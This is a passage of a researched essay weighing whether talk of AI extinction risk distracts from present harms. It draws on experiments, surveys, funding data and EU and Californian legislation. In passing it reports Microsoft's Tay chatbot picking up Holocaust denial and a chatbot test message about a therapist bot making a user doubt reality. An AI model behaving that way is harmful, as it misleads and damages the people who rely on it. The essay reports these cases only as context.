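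The Dutch case partly supports both sides. A democracy discovered the injustice, admitted it and is compensating the victims, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. But an ordinary institution did the harm, and repairing the damage has taken many years. A faster disaster, or one that money couldn't repair, would be much harder to correct this way.

Readers can't rely on the essay for reassurance about present harms. A review on the legal site Jotwell points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against problems such as deepfakes and lost jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism about catastrophe is also conditional. They write in their follow-up that policymakers must either invest heavily in resilience or end up taking extraordinary measures that are more burdensome and less effective. That investment would be unnecessary if AI gave no serious cause for concern.

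## Whether talk of the singularity crowds out nearer risks

The distraction claim is that talk of the singularity draws attention away from nearer harms like the Dutch benefits scandal. This is a claim about cause and effect, and it could be true whether or not a singularity is coming.

Critics who say that talk of the singularity crowds out nearer risks may be referring to at least four things: public concern, media coverage, research money and the policy agenda. These can change separately. A newspaper could run front-page stories about killer robots for a month without changing what its readers fear, and a few executives could persuade a minister to hold a summit on superintelligence while most voters ignore the subject.

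### How the claim developed

Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman made an early version of the complaint in their report on a panel of AI researchers that met in 2008 and 2009. They lamented a habit of dwelling on radical long-term outcomes, mainly in public discussion of the field.

In *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L* (2015), the philosopher Luciano Floridi compares two opposing groups to churches. Singularitarians believe that superintelligence is coming and may dominate humanity, while AItheists believe that machines can never think. He thinks both are wrong, but he calls the Singularitarians' view "irresponsibly distracting", a worry for people in rich countries who forget about famine, terrorism, financial crises and environmental disasters.

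Few of these evils have much to do with AI, though Floridi does warn in the same essay that people may misuse digital technology. A year later, in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he changed his emphasis and asked readers to "stop worrying about sci-fi scenarios" and turn to the actual challenges of AI. His example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and removed 16 hours later because it had picked up Holocaust denial from the messages people sent it.

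Both essays are about public concern, but their claims need different tests. An experiment might show that reading about superintelligence leaves people just as worried about biased software, yet those people might still think less about famine.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a 2022 interview study, reports a similar worry about public understanding. One expert pointed out that stories about AGI are vivid and easy to tell, which doesn't mean that AGI poses the greatest risk.

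The dispute intensified in 2023. In May, leading AI scientists and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In June, the editors of *Nature* responded that people should stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*). Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarize the editors' reasons, which concern the policy agenda and who sets it. The editors argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other to build AI, which weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion of what the rules should be.

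Other critics also raised concerns about money and research. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased software, said in October 2023 that playing down existing harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention". In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained that too much AI research came from companies or from academic groups that depend on industry funding, and they wanted policy based on better science. The *Washington Post* reported that elite universities like Stanford had become fixated on an AI apocalypse, which suggests that work on nearer risks was losing talented students as well as money.

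Few of these critics explained how the diversion works. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google vice president who thinks AGI has already arrived, and three co-authors tried to in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about what matters, so a whole society can end up fixed on one subject. This is plausible, but it doesn't tell us which subjects get less attention as a result, since a news story about extinction could replace one about football as easily as one about algorithmic bias.

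In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, extended the criticism to promises about AGI. It argues that companies use the prospect of AGI to attract investment, and governments use it as an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens. One of its examples is Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who has suggested building more data centres in the hope that AGI will solve climate change, because people won't coordinate well enough to solve it themselves. The institute thinks that warnings about extinction have much the same effect, because they make AI look all-powerful and reduce the policy debate to whether development should go faster or slower.

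Milton Mueller, director of the Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, also writes about the effect on the policy agenda. His article *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in December, has a subtitle describing AGI as an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) summarizes an earlier version. Mueller traces much of the urgency about governing AI to the belief that AGI could wipe out humanity. He attributes that belief to three related fallacies, including the idea that a machine could have general intelligence at all.

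Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* makes the more modest argument that AGI is too poorly defined to guide research or policy. It cites a survey in which 76 per cent of 475 AI researchers thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey predates most of the recent progress, but the objection to the vague definition still holds.

Floridi and Mueller rely heavily on the claim that AGI is implausible. If they are right, any time a legislator spends on it is wasted. But that time isn't necessarily taken from biased software, because the legislator might otherwise have spent it on farm subsidies. And if an intelligence explosion is a real danger, it may be right to spend some effort on it even if nearer problems get less. Calling something a distraction therefore involves both a judgement about the size of the risks and a claim about where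 the attention came from. People can test that claim even if they disagree about the risks.

### The Zurich experiments

The best test so far is about public concern. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different people. The February experiment had 3,000 American participants, the May experiment had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June experiment had 4,800 Americans.

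Three groups in each experiment read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about AI as a threat to human survival, another about immediate harms to society, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't influence the answers.

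Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause a given outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how serious it would be, so in the second experiment they also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment measured capability, likelihood and impact.

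In the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They expected both kinds of harm to have about the same impact, which is surprising because existential harm could mean the end of humanity. Job losses, misinformation and bias remained the top concerns even among people who had just read about extinction.

People who read the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause existential harm higher than the control group did, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 points in the third. If talk of extinction distracts the public from immediate risks, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings of those risks. The table shows these ratings.

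| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

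A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines have no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would produce three or four false alarms on average, so they adjusted the p-values upwards to allow for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is clearly more than chance. The only decrease, 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance and is exactly what a believer in the distraction claim would predict. It didn't appear again in the third experiment, which had more participants who each rated more statements, so it may have been due to chance. But the third experiment had no British participants, so it didn't fully repeat the second.

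Calculations from the unadjusted p-values in the third experiment suggest that a distraction effect of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale is unlikely for any of the ratings. A drop from 7 to 6.8 would hardly justify alarm about attention being diverted from nearer risks.

That is good evidence about the effect of brief reading. Participants saw five headlines once and answered soon afterwards, while the critics are worried about years of films, interviews and open letters. People recruited through a survey website may also differ from the general public. Another weakness is that participants could give every risk a 10, so the ratings don't show which risk they would prioritize when their time is limited, such as when choosing which campaign meeting to attend on their one free evening.

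Hoes and Gilardi's title is a little stronger than their results. They found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, goes further and concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Complements are goods that people buy together, like printers and ink, so if worries about AI were complements, extinction headlines would also raise concern about bias. The first experiment supports this, but the effect was weaker in the third.

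### Making people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2025 test that did force people to choose between messages about AI. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The test used 18 short messages, three for each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each of the 1,063 American respondents answered 15 questions, and for each question they chose the most and least compelling of four randomly picked messages. Each respondent saw each message three or four times on average, which is enough to rank the themes.

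Of the six themes, jobs ranked first and children also did well. Existential risk ranked last, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. The choice of messages affected some of the results. One message, about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. With only three messages per theme, a better-written message about extinction might have changed the ranking too, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style of persuasion.

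The test doesn't measure distraction directly, because nobody checked whether reading about extinction made the messages about jobs less persuasive. But if extinction is the least persuasive thing campaigners can say about AI, it is unlikely to have drawn the public's attention away from jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues consider the existential risk real and want to mobilize the public to demand rules for AI. They recommend talking about jobs and children because they think people will then support measures that also reduce the larger dangers. A critic could use this to argue that campaigners themselves have been distracted, since they may have spent years on a message that moves few people when they could have been building support for action on harms that people already care about. Survey answers would not reveal that missed opportunity.

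### The critics' best reply

Public opinion was never the main concern of most critics since 2023. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that the Zurich result leaves open what happens to agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. These are scarcer than concern. A foundation can't give the same million dollars to two projects, a doctoral student writes one thesis, and a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings.

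A few people can also change what an institution works on without changing average opinion. Suppose a country has 40 million voters and a ministry where 20 officials work on discrimination by AI. If 10 of them switch to extinction risk, the ministry has halved its work on discrimination, but no survey of voters would detect the change.

Trippenbach and colleagues unintentionally strengthen this reply. In June 2025 they surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers note that elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public cares little about. Voters' views on AI may therefore be a poor guide to government policy.

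The reply shows that the Zurich experiments can't settle the matter, but it isn't evidence that institutions have been distracted. Critics need data on what experts, journalists, funders and governments have done to show that. Such data exist but are much weaker evidence than a good experiment.

### Experts, searches and headlines

If talk of extinction dominated experts' thinking, most of them should name similar dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. If they had picked at random, about 12.5 per cent of them would have chosen each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent of the experts, followed by the centralization of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent).

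The experts' concerns are spread widely, but the survey question covered only five years, which steers people away from dangers they expect later. A single survey also can't show what the experts would have chosen without the extinction debate.

To see whether attention moved, Swoboda and colleagues use figures from before and after the debate, taken from a 2023 review by Grunewald. He works in AI governance and describes himself as closer to people who worry about existential risk than to their critics. He compared Google searches about existential risk with searches for 14 topics, people and organizations connected with present harms, starting in January 2022 and allowing for general interest in AI.

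Ten of the 14 search terms showed no clear link with interest in existential risk. As that interest rose, searches for Emily Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League also rose, while searches for copyright and "AI ethics" fell. The fall for copyright was moderate, about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of increased interest. Even so, people searched for both copyright and AI ethics more after the burst of extinction news in spring 2023 than before it. Both findings can be true if other events, such as lawsuits against AI companies, increased searches for copyright by more than the extinction news reduced them.

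Grunewald calls this weak evidence, since something his model leaves out could have influenced both kinds of search. The result is still mixed, and the two topics that may have lost attention are among those critics care about.

He also counted the Twitter followers of well-known critics and found that they gained followers at least as quickly during the news coverage of extinction risk as before. Meredith Whittaker, Arvind Narayanan and Emily Bender each had a sudden jump in followers around that time. The dispute probably helped them, because journalists who write about a warning look for somebody who disagrees with it. But people who follow Bender for her attacks on doomsday talk may not learn much about biased software, so the critics' fame is an imperfect measure of attention to their cause.

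Later search data suggest that the public paid little attention to talk of extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through all the open letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero through years of warnings about human extinction and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

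Media coverage is the least studied of the four. Hoes and Gilardi cite a 2023 study of British headlines by Roe and Perkins to support the view that alarming coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That is evidence of which fears newspapers prefer to cover, but not of whether they dropped other stories to make room. A proper test would count articles about bias, surveillance and lost jobs over several years and check whether they became rarer as articles about extinction became more common. It would also have to allow for growth in total AI coverage. If a newspaper goes from 10 articles a month on bias and none on extinction to 20 on each, the number of articles on bias has doubled even though their share of the coverage has halved.

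### Research money

The worry about money is older than ChatGPT. Hoes and Gilardi trace it to a 2016 article in *Nature*, in which Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo described a blind spot in AI research. Grunewald collected a small set of figures on grants. They show that the Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, gave money to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute both before and after the extinction debate took off.

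| Recipient | Grant in 2021 | Grant in August 2023 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | from $114,000 to $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years | from $333,000 to $550,000 |

In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms, but they did not say how soon they would spend it.

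These grants are good evidence against a sudden collapse in funding, but much weaker evidence against a slow shift, because foundations take months to decide on a grant and may have settled these before the debate could affect them. Ford also had a long-standing interest in the subject. The table doesn't cover the funders most likely to change their minds, which are those without an existing commitment, such as a technology billionaire choosing a first cause or a government setting up a new research programme.

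The figures also exclude funding for research on existential risk. If that funding grew faster, present harms may have received a smaller share of a larger total. Whether this counts as crowding out depends on what the new donors would otherwise have funded. Some might have supported research on biased software, but a donor who cares only about extinction might have supported work on pandemics or nuclear weapons.

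The AI Now Institute is concerned with much larger sums. It thinks that talk of AGI helps sustain investment in generative AI, which grew almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion, according to an annual index that Swoboda and colleagues cite. The institute compares the present boom with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s, hoping for general advances in AI. The program failed to meet its own goals.

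Swoboda and colleagues reply that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Investors saw a product that millions of people wanted, and the same product made other people worry about where AI was heading, so investment and fear both rose without one causing the other. This is convincing about warnings but less convincing as a reply to the AI Now Institute, which blames the promise of AGI at least as much as the threat. Companies do make that promise to investors. But even if it brought in billions, most of that money would never have gone to studying algorithmic bias, because investors who lost interest in AGI would probably look for other profitable investments.

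### The policy agenda

The most serious version of the claim is that talk of existential risk changes what governments do. Swoboda and colleagues set it out as a formal argument. Its first premise is that such talk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
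- It leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if these effects exist, talk of existential risk distracts from the real harms of today's AI. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether such talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organized a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he has a stake in the answer.

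On the second effect, they accept that executives are prominent but doubt that extinction talk made them so. Tobacco and energy executives also gained great influence over policy, through money and by playing down the dangers of their products. An industry that exaggerated its dangers to avoid regulation would be taking an odd risk, because frightened voters usually want more rules.

Their evidence on the third effect is thin. They mention that Google's chief executive publicly called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model unacceptable, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. The first example shows that a company will talk about a present harm once it has become an embarrassment, but not what companies prefer to talk about when they have a choice. Thorstad, whose objections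 to the singularity hypothesis are about growth, argued in a 2024 blog post that companies use existential risk to look responsible and escape pressure over present harms. His evidence is also thin, because a plausible motive doesn't show that the tactic worked.

Swoboda and colleagues' evidence about politicians comes mostly from California's governor, who signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs as well as larger dangers. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) These examples show that governments can deal with both kinds of risk at once, but not how much more a government would have done about bias if nobody had mentioned extinction.

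The critics' best example is the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organizers explained that countries could deal with these problems better at home or through other international bodies. That is reasonable, provided that somebody does deal with them, but campaigners who wanted heads of government to discuss discrimination still lost an unusual opportunity.

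Environmental policy offers a loose comparison. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of all deaths, but climate change gets far more attention from world leaders. Grunewald cites Santosh Harish, an expert on air pollution, who doesn't think climate change distracted from air pollution. In his account, rich countries turned to climate change after they had brought air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. Dirty air is hard to forget because people breathe it every day, but the victims of an unfair algorithm may not know that one was involved, so their problem could be easier to push off the agenda.

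Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A regulator mainly worried about biased decisions might require companies to clean their training data of prejudice, while one worried about losing control of AI might consider that useless and demand tests instead. If a regulator has the resources to enforce only one of these rules, one of the two risks goes unaddressed. The laws governments have passed are better evidence of how often they face such a choice than opinion polls or search data.

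## What lawmakers in Europe and California acted on

If talk of extreme risk displaces action on present harms, laws against extreme risks should advance while laws against present harms stall, and attention to extreme risks must be the reason the others stall. For example, a committee might spend its few hearing days on runaway AI and never reach a bill on hiring software. But if legislators drop the hiring bill because employers object to the cost, talk of extreme risk did not displace it, even if they pass a law on extreme risk the same week.

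The European Union and California make a useful test because lawmakers in both places have dealt with both kinds of risk since 2024.

### High-risk uses and general-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets separate duties for AI used for sensitive purposes and for the large models behind many AI products.

The EU AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems cover most of the harms that critics of extinction talk care about. Even a simple system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists recruitment, credit scoring, education, migration and the courts as high-risk uses, along with AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Act's list also includes systems that authorities use to grant or reclaim benefits, so a program like the one in the Dutch scandal would probably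 be high-risk. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to check its data for bias and make sure a person can overrule the ranking.

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. These duties have little to do with extreme risk, but developers of the most capable models must also test for "systemic risks", reduce them and report serious incidents. The lawmakers' examples include biological weapons and models that copy themselves or train other models, but also discrimination and disinformation.

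In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus. The main dates are now as follows.

| Rules | Apply from | Original date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| European Commission's power to fine developers of these models | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
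| Ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | new |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk products, such as lifts | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2027 |

These dates had not changed as of late November 2026. The Omnibus attaches no further conditions to them, so Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension.

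At first sight this looks like displacement. The Commission can already fine the developer of a powerful model, but a company that sells biased recruitment software doesn't have to meet the Act's requirements until December 2027. The delay may also cost more than sixteen months of protection. The duties cover a system that is already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline, so a recruitment program launched in November 2027 could stay on sale unchanged for years. (Systems for public authorities have to comply eventually in any case.)

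### Why the EU delayed the high-risk duties

In the introduction to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers attribute the delay mainly to technical standards and national enforcement authorities not being ready on time. A standard turns a general duty into requirements an engineer can check, for example by specifying how to test recruitment software for bias. Without one, a company has to guess what will satisfy the regulator, and lawmakers concluded that this would make compliance much more expensive.

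Officials' explanation that the delay is technical is plausible, although they have an obvious interest in describing a retreat that way. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen said "this is not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Joerg Heidrich, an IT lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought the delay inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the original deadline.

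The official reasons also explain why the rules for models stayed on schedule. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, and their developers can follow a code of practice while they wait for standards. The high-risk duties depend on authorities in 27 countries and on standards for products as different as toys and medical devices. The rules for models could easily be ready first, regardless of how much anyone talked about extinction. Lawmakers had set the dates for those rules in 2024, and the Omnibus didn't move them earlier.

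A defender of the distraction claim could reply that the Commission itself was late. Lawmakers mention delays to the standards, which separate organizations write, but also to guidance and to "common specifications", which the Commission can adopt as a substitute for standards. Officials who spent 2025 on the rules for large models might otherwise have written the guidance and specifications. In the Omnibus, lawmakers also tell the Commission to give its AI Office enough staff, which suggests that they worried about a shortage. This is the most plausible way displacement could have happened in Europe, but showing that it did would take evidence of how officials divided their time.

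There is more evidence of pressure from business. TRT World mentions reports that large American and European technology companies lobbied for looser rules, and that Washington also raised concerns. The public argument was also about cost. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the Omnibus only delayed the excessive demands on high-risk systems without removing them. People who thought the rules too heavy had reason to want a delay regardless of their views on an intelligence explosion.

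### The ban on intimate images

Lawmakers used the same Omnibus to address a present harm by banning "nudification" apps. Biometric Update's *EU pushes AI Act deadlines for high-risk systems, including biometrics* attributes the ban to a surge in sexualized deepfakes, including some made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

The ban covers AI systems whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers other systems if people can predictably and repeatedly use them to make such material and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. For example, an ordinary image generator would be illegal if pupils could easily use it to undress a classmate in a photograph and the company had done little to stop them. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7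 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Omnibus also allows more companies and public bodies to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. Neither change makes up for the delay to the high-risk duties, but together they suggest that European lawmakers still cared about present harms.

### California in 2024

California's legislature passes its bills by early autumn, and the governor signs or vetoes them within a few weeks. This makes it easy to compare what happened to different kinds of bill in the same season.

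California's main bill on extreme AI risk in 2024 was SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would have applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ calculations to train. Their developers would have had to give the state's attorney general their safety plans and be able to switch the models off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the attorney general could have held developers liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety.

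Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This comes close to rejecting the claim that there is less to worry about without artificial general intelligence, since he didn't think danger requires a very large or general system.

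He had meanwhile signed 18 other AI bills according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, or 17 according to Law360's *California Governor Signs 17 AI-Related Laws, Creates Task Force* (2024). Several dealt with political deepfakes, though a court blocked one of these. Others protected performers from unauthorized digital copies. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, describes further laws that extended the ban on child pornography to AI-generated material and required automated phone calls to disclose artificial voices. As Swoboda and colleagues also noticed, concern about catastrophic risks did not displace action on present harms here, since the laws on present harms passed and the bill on catastrophic risks was vetoed.

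### California in 2025

California's next legislative session fits the displacement argument best. On 29 September 2025, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to the bill he had vetoed. Courthouse News reports that developers of the most advanced models must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the California Governor's Office (2025) says the attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that break it.

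Two weeks later Newsom vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which would have regulated how employers use AI to hire, promote, discipline and fire people. The veto stopped a bill on a present harm after a law on extreme risk had advanced, much as critics of extinction talk would expect.

But Newsom complained that the bill would impose "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools", according to HR Dive, and his stated reasons were unrelated to extreme risk. An employer might, for instance, have had to send notices about a simple program that helped assign shifts. Law360 reports that business groups had opposed the bill. Newsom signed other laws on present harms that season. KESQ's *Governor Newsom signs bills on AI, child safety, and antisemitism* mentions safeguards for children who use chatbots, age verification and higher penalties for distributing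 deepfake pornography.

### California in 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed laws on both subjects. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess the safety of AI systems. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports. Because SB 813 is voluntary, it is a fairly weak safeguard against catastrophe. Illinois had gone further in July by requiring outside audits of large AI developers, according to MLex (2026).

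On 30 September Newsom signed SB 947, a new version of the No Robo Bosses Act. From July 2027, an employer who relies primarily on an automated system to fire or discipline someone must have a person confirm the decision from the underlying information or other evidence, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. For example, if warehouse software recommended firing a packer for working too slowly, a manager would have to look at the records. If they showed that the packer's scanner had been broken, the employer couldn't use the recommendation. The packer could also ask for a description of the personal data the system had used.

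The new law is much narrower than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It doesn't cover hiring, promotion or independent contractors. But he signed it together with laws that stop employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions and require them to disclose when automation causes a mass layoff. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes two more laws from that season, which stop hospitals from replacing a clinician's judgement with AI and bar educational software companies from training AI on students' data.

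State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 7, SB 947 and SB 813. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, he justified SB 813 by warning that the most powerful AI systems "pose real threats to humanity". In the same session he got a law passed to protect workers from dismissal by software. His concern about extreme risk evidently didn't stop him from acting on a present harm, though one senator's record can't show what happened to other people's priorities.

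| Season | Extreme risk | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed | Laws on deepfakes, digital copies and robocalls signed |
| 2025 | SB 53 signed | SB 7 vetoed; laws on chatbots and deepfake pornography signed |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405 signed | SB 947 signed, with laws on surveillance and layoffs |

### Explanations that fit better

In California, displacement could explain only one veto in three years, and the only evidence for it is the veto's timing. Three years under one governor are too few to rule out a small effect. But a strong effect should have been visible in 2026, when company heads were publicly warning about the dangers of AI. Newsom still signed a series of laws that year to protect workers, patients and students.

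Industry pressure explains the vetoes better, because it applies to both kinds of bill. Silicon Valley opposed SB 1047 and business groups opposed SB 7. Newsom vetoed both, and a year after each veto he signed a less demanding law on the same subject. SB 53 kept SB 1047's safety plans and incident reports but dropped the requirement to be able to switch a model off. SB 947 kept SB 7's human review of dismissals but dropped its rules on hiring. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law at the first attempt in that session. Newsom may have sincerely agreed with the objections, so this doesn't prove that lobbying decided the outcome. But a bill's cost to businesses would have predicted his vetoes better than whether it was about extinction.

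Unfinished standards best explain Europe's delay, though the same kind of pressure probably contributed. The standards can't explain the Californian vetoes, because those bills failed before anyone had to implement them.

Electoral incentives may explain which present harms get attention. Newsom signed the worker protection laws weeks before the midterm elections and has not ruled out running for president in 2028, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. Jobs and children, the subjects of many of the Californian laws, were also among the most persuasive themes in Trippenbach and colleagues' test of messages. Politicians who want votes therefore have good reason to act on them, regardless of what experts say about superintelligence.

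Lawmakers may be slower to act on harms that voters rarely see, such as an algorithm's unfair decisions. The EU's ban on fake intimate images of real people became law within eight months of the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, after such images had spread online. The duties that would protect job applicants from biased software became law in 2024 but won't apply until the end of 2027.
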